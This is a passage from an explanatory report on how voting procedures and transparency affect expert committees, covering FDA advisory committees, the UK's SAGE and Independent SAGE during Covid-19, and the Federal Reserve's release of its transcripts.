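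To test this, the researchers needed to measure how widely a discussion ranged. They used Word2Vec, a program that learns from a large body of text and gives each word a position in a space of 100 dimensions, so that words with similar meanings are close together. Each transcript then becomes a cloud of points. A meeting that stays on one subject produces a compact cloud, while one that moves between side effects, the design of the trial and how patients will take the drug at home produces a larger one. The researchers' measure, InfoDiversity, is the logarithm of the cloud's volume:

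InfoDiversity = ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ₁₀₀

Each *λ* is the variance of the points, a measure of their spread, along one of 100 perpendicular directions. After the change in voting, InfoDiversity rose by about 3.3, which means variance increased by an average of about 3.3 percent in each direction. The yearly estimates jump between 2006 and 2008, which fits a change of procedure better than a slow trend.

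The increase was uneven, however. Variance shrank slightly along the five directions where it was largest and grew slightly along 93 of the other 95. Because the formula adds up logarithms, a 1 percent increase in variance in a minor direction counts as much as the same increase in a major one. The growth was therefore mostly in less prominent parts of the discussion. InfoDiversity also cannot distinguish a neglected safety problem from a digression.

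After the FDA's change, the share of questions that mentioned a fellow voting member by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 percent, and members' speaking times became more equal. Language-analysis software rated the discussions as more positive and more spontaneous, and found that members differed less in how much confidence they projected.

The researchers then estimated how much of the fall in unanimity came from changes in the discussion. In their statistical model of unanimous votes, the new procedure had an effect of −0.528 in log-odds, which shrank to −0.247 when they added InfoDiversity. They calculate that wider discussion accounted for 52.5 percent of the effect. Because the remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, they conclude that wider discussion mattered more than the end of herding.

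That conclusion is too strong. The remaining effect has a standard error of 0.230, so the data are consistent both with no effect and with one as large as the original −0.528. Also, a drug that is hard to judge will probably lead to both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote, whatever the procedure. The model controls for some signs of difficulty, such as special FDA designations, but if later committees got harder cases in ways that these controls missed, the estimated effect of discussion would include disagreement that the drugs caused.

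The voting procedure may not have caused the changes in discussion, either. The FDA's guidance also asked chairs to draw out every member's views before the vote. If chairs did so, members would have asked more questions, shared speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics, even if their incentives had stayed the same. An agency that copies the voting procedure but not the advice to chairs might not get the same results.

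Discussion seems to be worth the time it takes. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) modeled 803 questions that FDA committees voted on between 2007 and 2020. They trained a program to learn which phrases in members' explanations of their votes go with a yes and which with a no, then used it to score the presentations and answers of company and FDA staff. In their model, members learn from these answers and keep asking questions until enough of them are ready to vote. Most committees behaved as though everyone had to be ready, so a majority could not easily cut off a doubter.

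By their estimates, halving or abolishing the time for questions would generally make the committees' advice much less accurate. Like Newham and Midjord, they infer accuracy from a model, not from what later happened to the products. They also assume that members have no private information, because everyone hears the same answers, while the herding models start from the assumption that members do. Neither model can therefore show how far discussion removes the reasons for herding.

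### Whether the recommended drugs were safer

The *Management Science* researchers followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had then approved. They counted a drug as a mistake if it later left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective, or if the FDA added a boxed warning, its most serious label warning, or strengthened an existing one.

| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted simultaneously |
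|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Boxed warning added, among drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Boxed warning strengthened, among drugs approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Committees recommended 72 percent of new drugs after the change, up from 67 percent before it, so they did not reduce such mistakes simply by turning down a larger share of drugs. Nobody can count the opposite mistake, rejecting a good drug, because the FDA usually follows a negative vote and the drug rarely reaches patients.

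There were too few withdrawals to show much. If the 11 withdrawals had been spread at random across the 215 drugs, six or more would have fallen among the earlier 70 about one time in ten. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in new boxed warnings, but the earlier drugs had been on sale for longer and dangers often take years to appear, so a fair comparison has to allow for time on the market.

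The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares drugs after the same length of time on the market. At any given point, a drug from the later period had about 6 percent of the earlier drugs' risk of receiving a new boxed warning. Its estimated risk of withdrawal was about a quarter of the earlier drugs', but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. The estimated risk of a strengthened warning was almost five times as high in the later period, but that estimate was too uncertain to show whether the risk rose or fell.

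It is hard to believe that a new way of voting reduced the risk by 94 percent. The estimate is based on just 20 warnings, in a model that adjusts for more than a dozen features of the meetings, and such estimates are unstable. The FDA may instead have become readier to warn when it approved a drug, which would have left it fewer warnings to add later. The table shows that it put a boxed warning on 27 of the 70 earlier drugs (39 percent) at approval, and on 77 of the 145 later drugs (53 percent).

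The researchers regard a boxed warning at approval as a sign that the committee recognized the danger in time, and this may well explain some of the increase. But the FDA decides what goes on the label, and it could have grown more cautious for its own reasons, particularly after the trouble over Vioxx. A later warning also does not always mean that a committee judged badly, since a rare side effect may not show up in a trial of a few thousand people.

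### What else changed around 2007

Because the committees switched at about the same time, the researchers had no comparison group that kept voting in turn. Anything else that changed in the same period could have caused the differences they found. The most obvious candidate is the 2007 tightening of conflict-of-interest rules.

The economic study *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* found that average expertise on drug committees fell sharply after the law that capped waivers effectively excluded members with financial ties. The study found little evidence that these members had been voting in their own financial interest.

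The conflict rules are a poor explanation for the wider discussions. In the *Management Science* data, committees whose members had larger financial conflicts tended to have wider discussions, perhaps because the FDA granted waivers mainly to people with knowledge it could not easily find elsewhere. Excluding them should have narrowed the discussion. The rules might still have affected drug safety, since committees may have let through fewer bad drugs with fewer votes from the kind of members who, in Pham-Kanter's study, leaned toward the company under review.

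The main results held when the researchers compared only the three years on each side of the change, compared meetings under the same chair, and looked at committees on which at least three-quarters of the members had served both before and after 2007. They also held when the researchers left out 23 later meetings at which members voted by raising their hands and could still see one another's votes. Google searches and *Wall Street Journal* articles showed no significant change in public interest in the committees. These checks make it less likely that a gradual trend or a change of personnel explains the results, but they cannot rule out another change that happened at the same time.

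The share of unanimous votes also depends on the mix of products under review. In Canen and Iaryczower's data, 39 percent of votes after the change were unanimous, compared with 26 percent in the *Management Science* study. Their sample included many more questions on general FDA proposals, and the rate ranged from 21 percent on the psychiatric drugs committee to 76 percent on the pediatric committee. Comparing the overall rate before and after 2007 is therefore misleading unless the comparison adjusts for which committees met, as the *Management Science* study does.

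The choice of cases can greatly affect the result, as medical devices show. The FDA's device panels began to vote electronically in May 2010. *PMA Advisory Panels* (Gibbs and Gibbs, 2018) compared 37 panels from before the change with 52 from after it. The average share of yes votes rose from 71 to 80 percent, though the difference could be due to chance. If anything, votes on devices became less divided, although many people had expected members to disagree more once they could not hear one another's votes.

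But the FDA changed the questions on the same day. Device panels had voted on whether to approve a device, and now they voted separately on whether it was safe, whether it worked and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The later applications may also have been stronger. In a second article under the same title, Gibbs and Gibbs (2019), in *PMA Advisory Panels*, found that the FDA had approved 26 of the 37 earlier devices and 48 of the 52 later ones, and suggested that the agency now sent a device to a panel only if it met a fairly high standard. Panel members would agree on good devices under any procedure, which could hide an increase in independent voting.

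The earlier device panels may not all have voted in turn. Gibbs and Gibbs describe members announcing their votes one after another, but the FDA's *Summary of Changes to CDRH's Advisory Committee Process* (2010) describes a move from a simultaneous show of hands to an electronic ballot. If the FDA's account is right, some of the panels Gibbs and Gibbs counted as sequential were already voting simultaneously, and their comparison partly measures the effect of replacing a show of hands with an electronic ballot.

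### Speaking order

Members who vote simultaneously still speak one at a time, and the speaking order may also matter. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, studied meetings of the heart devices panel between 1997 and 2005 where members disagreed. Members who spoke later were significantly more likely to end up in the minority. This also held in meetings with simultaneous voting, which some panels were already using, although the statistical evidence was weaker.

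All of these meetings took place before the 2007 change, so they cannot show whether the pattern continued afterward. But there is little reason to expect it disappeared, since the new procedure did not change who spoke first.

The study also found that when members voted in turn, those who voted later were more likely to be in the minority. Herding should have the opposite effect, because later voters have more votes to follow. One reason for the discrepancy is that Broniatowski and Magee included only divided panels, so a meeting where everyone followed the first few votes would have been left out. Another is that a member's seat determined both when she spoke and when she voted, so the late voters were also the late speakers.

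Speaking late could leave a member in the minority because the panel has already settled on which problems to discuss. Broniatowski's earlier work on the same panel offers some support for this. He mapped which members took up one another's topics and found that members were less likely to take up the topics of those who voted in the minority. He suggests that late speakers had less success getting the panel to discuss their concerns.

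The evidence does not show which came first. The chair, who decides the order of questions, might leave known skeptics until last, or members with doubts might prefer to wait. A chair could test this by randomizing the order at each meeting, which would take almost no effort.

*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* covers 49 device panel meetings held between 2011 and 2016, after the change. It found that members who spoke more were more likely to vote against the majority, perhaps because dissenters were trying to persuade the others or simply had more to explain. It did not examine the order of speakers. Biostatisticians spoke the most, and women spoke less than men. So even if speaking time became more equal after 2007, it was still unequal on the device panels.

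### Public votes before and after

Because members' votes were public under both procedures, these studies cannot show how members would have voted in private or under a secret ballot.

Newham and Midjord could separate herding from honest agreement because members heard earlier votes in only one of the two periods. The audience was present in both, so if a whole panel leaned toward yes because patients were watching, their model would probably treat this as a favorable view of the drug that members had held from the start. The *Management Science* study has the same limitation, because a member could have kept a doubt to herself for fear of the audience before or after 2007.

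The *Management Science* researchers guess that the voting procedure might matter less in closed meetings, because members under little outside scrutiny might already find it easier to share what they know. They add that differences in status and the wish to keep colleagues' good opinion exist in private meetings too. They had no closed committees to test this on. A direct test needs a committee whose own exposure to the public changed, as happened when the US Federal Reserve began to publish its transcripts.

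## SAGE's unpublished minutes in early 2020 and the founding of Independent SAGE

SAGE had advised the British government on Covid-19 in private since January 2020. By the end of May, while SAGE was still meeting, the government had published the minutes of its first 34 meetings and the names of nearly all the scientists who had attended. The government had earlier defended the secrecy in writing, and a public inquiry later questioned many of the people involved, so officials' fears about openness can be compared with what happened.

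### How SAGE reaches a single view

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser convenes and chairs SAGE in an emergency and invites experts suited to the problem. In 2020 the adviser was Patrick Vallance. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, co-chaired because the emergency concerned health. SAGE gives only scientific advice to COBR, the meetings at which ministers and officials coordinate the response to a crisis. Ministers weigh that advice against other considerations.

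The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, Heather Hallett's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), counts 105 SAGE meetings between January 2020 and February 2022, with contributions from more than 350 scientists. Much of the work took place in smaller groups. SPI-M, with 40 to 45 participants, modeled the epidemic, and SPI-B, with 18, studied behavior. NERVTAG, a standing committee of the health department, assessed the virus. According to the government's *SAGE explainer* (2020), each group agreed on its conclusions before passing them to SAGE. A modeler's doubt therefore reached ministers in writing only if both the group and SAGE agreed to include it. Ian Boyd, a former SAGE participant, wrote in The Conversation's *Coronavirus* that a dissenter should be listened to "but not necessarily heeded".

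People attend SAGE meetings either as participants, who debate the evidence, or as observers from government departments, who may ask questions or clarify points. Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, attended 89 meetings. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that her role was to listen to other people's evidence and challenge it as any scientist would (*23 November 2023*, 2023). After each meeting, a secretariat of civil servants drafted the minutes, the co-chairs signed them off, and they went out across government. The minutes recorded the group's view but not who had argued for what, whereas an FDA committee records each member's vote by name. The consensus format goes back to a 2010 review of the swine flu response led by Deirdre Hine, who wanted ministers to receive a unified statement of the science.

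Whitty told the inquiry that a SAGE consensus was meant to give a central view and, where necessary, the spread of opinion around it. But Hallett found that the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally graded how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M, thought that a single view gave ministers too few options and steered them towards one course of action. Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, but said that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and that observers heard the whole debate.

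Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, defended consensus advice. He argued that a prime minister who heard several conflicting opinions would ask which scientist to listen to, and then act on one person's view instead of one that many people had tested. On balance, Hallett agreed with him. One modeler estimated that reaching a consensus delayed the advice by two days at most, and Hallett thought the delay worthwhile.

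Before 2020, the government published SAGE's minutes once the emergency was over. It did so after the Zika outbreak of 2016 and the near collapse of a dam at Toddbrook Reservoir in 2019. It classified the minutes on the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury because they touched on national security, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The rule does little harm in a short emergency, since outsiders can read the advice while people are still arguing about what went wrong. For Covid-19, it would have kept the minutes of January 2020 private until SAGE stopped meeting two years later.

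### From the first meeting to the first minutes

SAGE held a precautionary first meeting on January 22, 2020. *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers* (Thacker, 2020) reports that criticism of SAGE's secrecy first appeared in March, in an editorial in *Nature*. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had already recommended in 2011 that SAGE's membership should not be secret.

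The secrecy became harder to defend once ministers began justifying their decisions by saying they were "following the science". Hallett counts some version of the phrase at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between March 17 and April 17. SAGE published its first two batches of research papers on March 20 and March 30, but no minutes or attendees' names. Greg Clark, the chair of the Commons committee, asked for the names and affiliations of every expert who had attended, the dates of the meetings and the make-up of the subgroups. He set a deadline of April 10 (Clark, 2020).

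In *Composition of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and subgroups*, Vallance (2020) replied on April 4 with the dates, the number of people in each subgroup and their fields, but not their names. He was following advice from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, and the usual procedure for COBR. He wrote that keeping the names private helped to protect members' safety and shielded them from lobbying and other "unwanted influence" that might make their advice less impartial. Members could say publicly that they had attended. The minutes, the supporting papers and the names of those who agreed to be named would come out once SAGE stopped convening.

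In his letter, Vallance gave reasons for withholding names but no separate reason for withholding the minutes, which SAGE could have published with the names removed. He later told the inquiry that the minutes stayed private because that was the established practice, and because of concerns about security and about confidentiality while ministers considered their options. The decision was up to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government.

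Boyd argued against openness more bluntly in ITV News' *What is the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies* (2020). He said many people outside "would love to get inside" and change what SAGE said, and that nobody would trust the process if they succeeded. He said complete transparency would be ideal, but "dark forces" trying to undermine science made it impossible.

On April 23, Vallance and Whitty (2020) told Clark that transparency mattered for public trust and promised to publish evidence papers about once a month. The next day the *Guardian* named 23 people who had attended SAGE. Two were political staff from the prime minister's office: Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's most senior aide, and Ben Warner, a data scientist who had worked with Cummings on the campaign to leave the European Union.

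Government figures gave different answers about publishing SAGE's membership and minutes. On April 27, Civil Service World's *Calls to publish SAGE attendee list rejected* (2020) reported that Dominic Raab, standing in for Johnson, had refused to publish the membership because it might expose members to "pressure" and "undue influence". That same day Vallance told journalists he now believed the names should come out sooner, according to *Covid-19* (2020), a news article in *The BMJ*. Hansard's *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies* (2020) records that on April 28 a minister, Lord Callanan, told the House of Lords that the names would be published within days but the minutes only at the end of the pandemic.

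The government published a list of 50 participants on May 4, and The New European reported that only two people had refused to appear on it. On May 29 the government released the minutes of all 34 meetings up to May 7. In the Government Office for Science's *Government publishes SAGE minutes*, Vallance said that openness was "a social imperative" and should not wait. The office held back the minutes of later meetings for a few more weeks because they still contained advice on live policy.

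Many names were still redacted. Research Professional News found that the May 7 minutes concealed one of 31 experts but four of the seven observers and officials. Vallance had justified secrecy as a way to protect the safety and impartiality of the scientific advisers. By the end of May almost all of those advisers had been named, and the people who remained anonymous were mostly government staff.

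After that, according to Hallett, SAGE's minutes and papers routinely came out within two weeks, unless ministers were still considering the policy or publication would endanger national security. But the government's own target was a month, and the Institute for Government notes that it did not always meet it. The *SAGE 37 minutes* (2020), from a meeting on May 19, appeared exactly a month later. The *SAGE 72 minutes* (2021), from a meeting on December 10, 2020 about the effects of vaccines, immunity and certification, appeared after almost seven months. The reason may well have been that ministers were still considering the policy, but outsiders most need to check advice when ministers are about to act on it.

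### Independent SAGE

David King, who was Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2000 to 2007, announced a rival panel in a newspaper interview on May 3. It first met the next day, live on YouTube, with King as chair. Research Professional News reported that the panel discussed the poor quality of data on the virus, vaccines, herd immunity, hospital capacity and the social and economic effects of the epidemic. The psychologist Susan Michie told the inquiry that the group was formed mainly because of secrecy about SAGE's members, minutes and reports. King also had doubts about the policy itself, and told *The Times* that he had begun thinking about such a group in February, when Britain's approach was diverging from the World Health Organization's advice to test as widely as possible.

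Independent SAGE held weekly live briefings from June 26, just after the government's daily press conferences ended. A July 2020 post from CRASSH, a humanities research center at the University of Cambridge, describes how they worked. Members of the public sent in questions, sometimes through a journalist. The best-placed expert answered, and others added to the answer. No minister was present. Some of the questions and answers went into the group's reports to the government on subjects such as reopening schools, testing and tracing, and the effect of the virus on ethnic minorities. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who advised the group, compared the briefings to letting the public sit in on a real SAGE meeting.

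The public could watch Independent SAGE's experts explain their views but, as the CRASSH post points out, could not see how they wrote the reports, so the drafting was as private as SAGE's. Viewers could, however, hear named scientists give reasons and see where they hesitated or corrected one another, which SAGE's minutes did not offer.

People soon confused the two bodies. On May 22 Independent SAGE published a report advising that June 1 was too early to reopen schools. Angela Rayner, the deputy leader of the Labour Party, tweeted that SAGE had reached this conclusion, and deleted the tweet after others accused her of spreading misinformation. Broadcasters sometimes introduced members of King's group as members of SAGE. When headlines called the group a "rival", King said that it was supplementing the existing advice and that science works best when scientists work together. His reply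 did not address the confusion, much of which came from the group's choice of name. The group also used the tagline "Following the Science" on its website to mock ministers, but in doing so it repeated their mistake of implying that science alone can settle a policy.

The choice of members drew criticism too. King convened the group himself, and two of its first members, Gabriel Scally and Allyson Pollock, had attacked SAGE in *The BMJ* less than a week earlier for lacking public health specialists. The group filled that gap, but with people who had already taken a position. The *Daily Mail* called it a left-wing cabal. King replied that ideology was irrelevant and that scientists gave advice while ministers decided. SAGE's own selection was not much more open. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first invitation list with the secretariat, and Vallance admitted to the inquiry that they had tended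 to choose scientists already "known". Leon Danon, a modeler on SPI-M, thought the group's advice suffered because modelers from two London institutions dominated it.

King's critics had a stronger argument about advocacy. At the first meeting he set two aims, leaving lockdown as quickly as possible and keeping deaths down, and said that neither conflicted with the needs of the economy. That is an economic and political judgment as well as a scientific one. The advice on schools is too, since calling a date "too soon" means weighing infections against lost teaching. King replied that ministers make the decisions, which is true, but they also make the decisions after hearing from a lobby group. Melanie Smallman, who studies science and society at University College London, called the name "Independent SAGE" an oxymoron because she thinks government advisers can never separate science from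 politics. If she is right, the official SAGE can't separate them either, and it is less open about this.

Independence also depends on who asks the questions. Martin McKee, a public health professor, complained to Thacker that SAGE "can only answer questions the government sends them". Independent SAGE's *Core team* (2024) lists him. His complaint is only partly right, because Hallett found that SAGE's subgroups could start their own work and that SPI-M did much of its research without being commissioned.

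King has said he doubts it was a coincidence that the government named SAGE's participants on the day his group first met. But on April 27, six days before King announced the group, Vallance had already promised to publish the names. The group more plausibly influenced the release of the minutes. On April 28, Callanan was still promising to publish them only at the end of the pandemic, and they came out a month later. But Vallance was also pressing for their release, and on May 21 a legal organization, the Open Society Justice Initiative (2020), had filed a freedom of information request. It is unclear which of these mattered most.

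### What earlier publication could have exposed

Research Professional News' *Sage minutes reveal 'lack of urgency, need for transparency'* reports that Devi Sridhar, a professor of global public health who was also advising the Scottish government, concluded from the released minutes that SAGE had not regarded the virus as containable from February on. She thought SAGE had gone straight to Britain's 2011 plan for pandemic flu, which assumes that the infection will spread through the population. SAGE had also judged that neither travel restrictions nor a ban on mass gatherings would do much to limit transmission.

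The most contestable statement was in the minutes of the eighth meeting, on February 18, when SAGE concluded that tracing the contacts of infected people would no longer be useful once the virus was spreading steadily in Britain. At that time Public Health England, the agency responsible, could handle only five cases a week. Sridhar objected that other countries had greatly expanded their tracing, and that health workers in war-torn parts of Africa had followed 25,000 contacts during Ebola outbreaks. According to extracts collected by Research Professional News, SAGE had also noted on February 4 that Britain could not substantially increase its testing capacity that winter.

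The number of cases an agency can trace depends on its funding and staffing, which ministers can change. While the minutes were secret, a staff shortage could be mistaken for a scientific finding, and ministers could say they were following it. If the minutes had been public, someone running a university laboratory or a local health department might have disputed the figure of five cases or offered to help.

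Whether they could have done so in time depends on how quickly the minutes appeared. Under the two-week practice that Hallett describes, the minutes of February 18 would have come out by March 3, before the government stopped community testing in mid-March. Under the one-month target, they would have come out on March 18, which was too late. Publication that would be prompt for a committee on food additives is very slow at the start of an epidemic. King said it was clear very early that cases were doubling every three to four days. At a doubling time of three and a half days, cases grow 16-fold in two weeks and almost 400-fold in 30 days.

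King and Sridhar judged SAGE with hindsight. Critics reading the minutes in March might have disagreed with one another, and ministers might have ignored them. Some of what went wrong would also have been hard to see in the minutes. John Edmunds, a modeler on SPI-M, told the inquiry that the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The experts' guesses about politics were limiting their modeling, and a reader of the minutes could have spotted this only by noticing which options were missing.

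Still, publication would have made it much harder for ministers to say they were "following the science". Whitty told the inquiry that the phrase was potentially misleading, because ministers were also, rightly, considering economic, social and operational matters. Vallance said it conflated the advice with the policy. Alex Thomas, the inquiry's expert witness on government decision-making, thought ministers had used it as a shield against blame. In April 2020, *The BMJ* cited reports that some SAGE advisers feared becoming "human shields" for ministers at a future inquiry. While the advice was secret, the advisers could not easily show where a decision departed from it.

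Publishing SAGE's advice solved only part of this problem, because the government did not publish the other advice ministers received. Linda Bauld, a public health professor at Edinburgh, told Thacker that the government was taking SAGE's advice selectively and nobody outside could see what it had weighed against the science. In September 2020, for example, a briefing paper advised the Chancellor, the finance minister, to "push back strongly" against a short lockdown. It called the economic effect catastrophic but contained no analysis of the cost of not locking down. Hallett thinks publishing the scientific advice alone may have given the false impression that nothing else counted.

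### Political staff at expert meetings

The *Guardian*'s report shifted the argument from transparency to interference. *The BMJ* described Cummings as an active participant in several meetings, while Downing Street denied that political advisers were influencing SAGE. David Davis, a Conservative member of Parliament, demanded that all non-scientists be removed. In the House of Lords, Lord Fox recalled the Soviet experts at Chernobyl, who had reacted slowly while party officials watched them.

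The minutes released in May list Cummings among the observers and officials at meetings on May 1. The *Addendum to twenty-second SAGE meeting on Covid-19* (2020) describes the role of government attendees as listening and, where appropriate, telling the experts about the government's work. Because SAGE's minutes don't attribute remarks, only a transcript could show whether Cummings kept to that role. In April, Vallance said that the official advice was whatever he reported from SAGE, but that he could not rule out Cummings also giving the prime minister his own opinion.

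Letting officials attend is useful because they hear how strong the evidence is and can tell the experts which measures are under consideration. The modelers who put off studying lockdowns in March 2020 needed that information. From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M meetings, and the inquiry heard that this gave a better understanding of which policies were conceivable. Vallance and Whitty took care not to tell SAGE what ministers had been discussing, which protected the experts from political pressure but left them to guess what ministers were considering.

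An aide who speaks to the prime minister every day can pass on a private version of the debate that no scientist has checked, and experts may hold back in front of him. Hallett supports having officials as observers but insists that decision-makers rely on the written advice. Her chapter on scientific advice reports no case of an observer changing SAGE's conclusions. The government could easily have published the observers' names from the start, since a senior official's attendance at a government meeting is not a private matter.

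### Whether the fears came true

The fear of threats was justified. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Van-Tam told the inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats, and that the police had asked the family in the middle of the night to move out for a few days. Julia Gog, a Cambridge mathematician who took part in SAGE, received abuse from people who thought scientists were "fair game". Vallance described photographers waiting outside advisers' houses and press reports that let readers work out a home address.

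It is much less clear that secrecy about SAGE would have prevented this abuse. Whitty and Van-Tam held senior public posts, and Whitty appeared at the televised press conferences. Sridhar, who received death threats, sat on the Scottish panel, not on SAGE. Gog's experience comes closer to what the security advisers had in mind, but she too described a flood of media requests, and Hallett does not say how her abusers found her. The inquiry did not compare the scientists named in May 2020 with the few who stayed anonymous. Whitty believes that scientific advice should be public by default and worries only about naming the scientists. He told the inquiry that if naming them puts their families in danger or drives the best of them away, the harm may outweigh the benefit.

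Hallett suggests that the government's own language may have contributed to the abuse, because "following the science" implied that scientists had dictated the restrictions. If so, secrecy may have made the scientists less safe, since people angry about lockdown could not read that SAGE had only advised. But scientists' work was also misread when it was published. In autumn 2020 the government helped justify a second lockdown with worst-case scenarios, which describe how bad things could realistically get if nobody acts. Many people took them for forecasts, and newspapers and politicians attacked the modelers when they did not come true.

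There is less evidence of lobbying than of threats. Hallett's chapter describes the threats at length but does not describe any attempt by a company or campaign to sway a SAGE participant, before or after the names appeared. Rob Weissman of Public Citizen, an American group that campaigns for open government, told Thacker that secrecy does not keep corporations out, because they already know who the advisers are, and that it leaves only the public uninformed.

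The government also continued to withhold the signed forms on which SAGE scientists had to declare their financial interests, the documents most useful for detecting improper influence. In December 2020 the Government Office for Science refused to give them to *The BMJ*, saying that it was looking for a way to publish them that complied with data protection law. The Commons committee had asked in 2011 for such declarations to be published, and British scientific committees normally keep a public register. In September 2020 journalists had reported that Vallance owned shares worth £600,000 in GlaxoSmithKline, which had agreed in July to supply the government with 60 million doses of vaccine. The government replied that he had no part in decisions about contracts.

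### Whether members spoke less freely

SAGE offers poor evidence of how publicity affects candor because, when its public exposure increased abruptly in May 2020, the pandemic, the questions ministers asked, and the people Vallance invited also changed. The minutes cannot show whether candor changed, because they omit who spoke and had always left out most disagreement. A secretariat that expects publication may also write blander minutes, even if the meeting was as frank as before.

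The only remaining evidence is testimony, and none of it suggests that members became more guarded after publication. Hallett reports that most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication of their advice, and records no complaint that it inhibited them. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that SAGE's process did not require anyone to suppress dissent, and noted that many participants had described it as robust and constructive. But witnesses at an inquiry have reason to say they spoke their minds, and they do not appear to have been asked to compare meetings before and after publication.

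When witnesses did complain that the experts were not challenging each other enough, they blamed something else. Woolhouse blamed the pressure for consensus, Danon blamed the dominance of a few institutions, and members of Welsh subgroups blamed a lack of diversity. The panels that advised the four governments of the United Kingdom also differed widely in what they published, and the report does not link those differences to any difference in candor:

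| Panel | Minutes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE (whole UK) | Public from May 29, 2020 | Published in batches from March 20, 2020 |
| Scottish Government Covid-19 Advisory Group | Short summaries from the start; full minutes from November 2, 2020 | Advice to ministers published on only two occasions |
| Technical Advisory Group (Wales) | Public from May 2020 | Nearly all public from May 2020 |
| Strategic Intelligence Group (Northern Ireland) | Never published | Not routinely published |

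Even ministers in Northern Ireland did not receive the panel's minutes. Arlene Foster, First Minister for most of the period, told the inquiry that elected decision-makers should have been able to see them and understand the reasons for dissenting views.

There is good reason to expect that publishing the minutes would have little effect on what SAGE's members said. They knew the minutes would not name speakers, so a rash remark could embarrass them only in front of the people in the room, as before. Publication did expose the group's conclusions, and that may make a group more careful without making its members less frank. Publicity may instead do harm by discouraging scientists from joining, which could worsen a panel's advice even if its members speak candidly. Sridhar said she did not know whether she would serve on such a group again, and Van-Tam feared that people would not sign up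 for roles like his in another pandemic.

### The inquiry's recommendations and the rules in 2026

Hallett concluded that SAGE had worked well and did not need fundamental change. She criticized the government for its lack of transparency at the start of the pandemic. She recommended that in a major emergency it publish the minutes of expert groups and its technical advice, including economic and social as well as scientific advice, "at the earliest opportunity". It could withhold material for good reasons such as national security, commercial confidentiality, personal safety or legal privilege.

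She also wanted the minutes to state how confident the group is and to explain what it is uncertain about and why. She thought the panel should offer ministers a range of options with advice on each, an approach that might have prompted the modelers to study a lockdown earlier. She did not ask for minority opinions to appear in full, because she thought recording every view would take too long in a crisis. To widen the choice of experts, the government should keep a register and update it through open calls for applications. Participants should have standard terms of appointment, including payment for time away from their jobs, access to support, and advice on security.

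The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed in its response, published on March 25, 2026. It already had a register of experts, and promised that in 2026 it would improve how it selects them. It described open calls as a longer-term ambition, because a large number of applications might be hard to manage. Participants already receive advice on personal and online security. By 2027, the Government Office for Science is to review their terms and draw up guidance on when it might compensate their employers.

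The response is more guarded about publication than the recommendation. It cites 2024 guidance that SAGE's papers and minutes will be published "as and when appropriate", and says that the Government Office for Science will try to publish them as soon as practicable. It makes no specific commitment to publish economic advice. It also reserves the right to withhold advice where publication could have "unintended or harmful outcomes", and leaves the government of the day to weigh that risk against factors including public opinion.

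The default has changed since January 2020, when the minutes would have stayed private until the emergency ended. But ministers and officials will judge whether publication is harmful, and they may find the advice inconvenient for other reasons. The response does not require them to explain a decision to withhold it or set a deadline for reviewing one. Hallett notes internal guidance that SAGE should publish from the outset of a future emergency, but the public guidance does not yet reflect this. The UK Government (2024) described the changes in the December 2024 version as factual amendments, corrected terminology and some additional detail, and postponed a full review until the relevant parts of the inquiry have finished.

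## The US Federal Reserve's publication of its meeting transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, provides the best-measured test of whether publication makes experts less candid, although it is not an advisory body. In 1993 its members learned that the public would eventually read what they had said in private meetings, and researchers now have nearly complete transcripts from before and after then.

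In practice the committee was also closer to an advisory panel than its powers suggest. Under Alan Greenspan, chairman from 1987 to 2006, other members gave opinions and sometimes disagreed, but Hansen and colleagues note that these members could rarely if ever push through a policy he did not want.

### What changed in 1993

The committee has 19 members and meets eight times a year. Seven members are governors, appointed by the US president and based in Washington. The other 12 are the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, who answer to their own banks' boards. All 19 join the discussion, and 12 of them vote.

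From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but first typed out nearly every word and kept the copies. This came out in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez, angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, was pressing the Fed to open up. Most members learned of the copies on a conference call on October 15. Greenspan was evasive with Gonzalez's committee at first, but the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay. According to Hansen and colleagues, it formally extended the rule to future meetings only in February 1995, though members had taken this for granted since November 1993.

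The public could already see how each member had voted, so publishing the transcripts newly revealed only what members said. The decision to publish came as a surprise and was not a response to how the meetings were going. This helps researchers, who would otherwise have to worry that a committee had opened up because its discussions were already changing. A few members had found out earlier in 1993, but when Hansen and colleagues left four of them out of the analysis, most of the measured effects became larger.

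### Why reputation could push members either way

In theory, publication can strengthen both the discipline effect and the conformity effect. In 2005 Andrea Prat showed how publication can push a single expert to conform. Bauke Visser and Otto Swank extended the argument to committees in 2007. Able people who study the same question tend to reach the same answer, so public disagreement makes outsiders doubt everyone involved.

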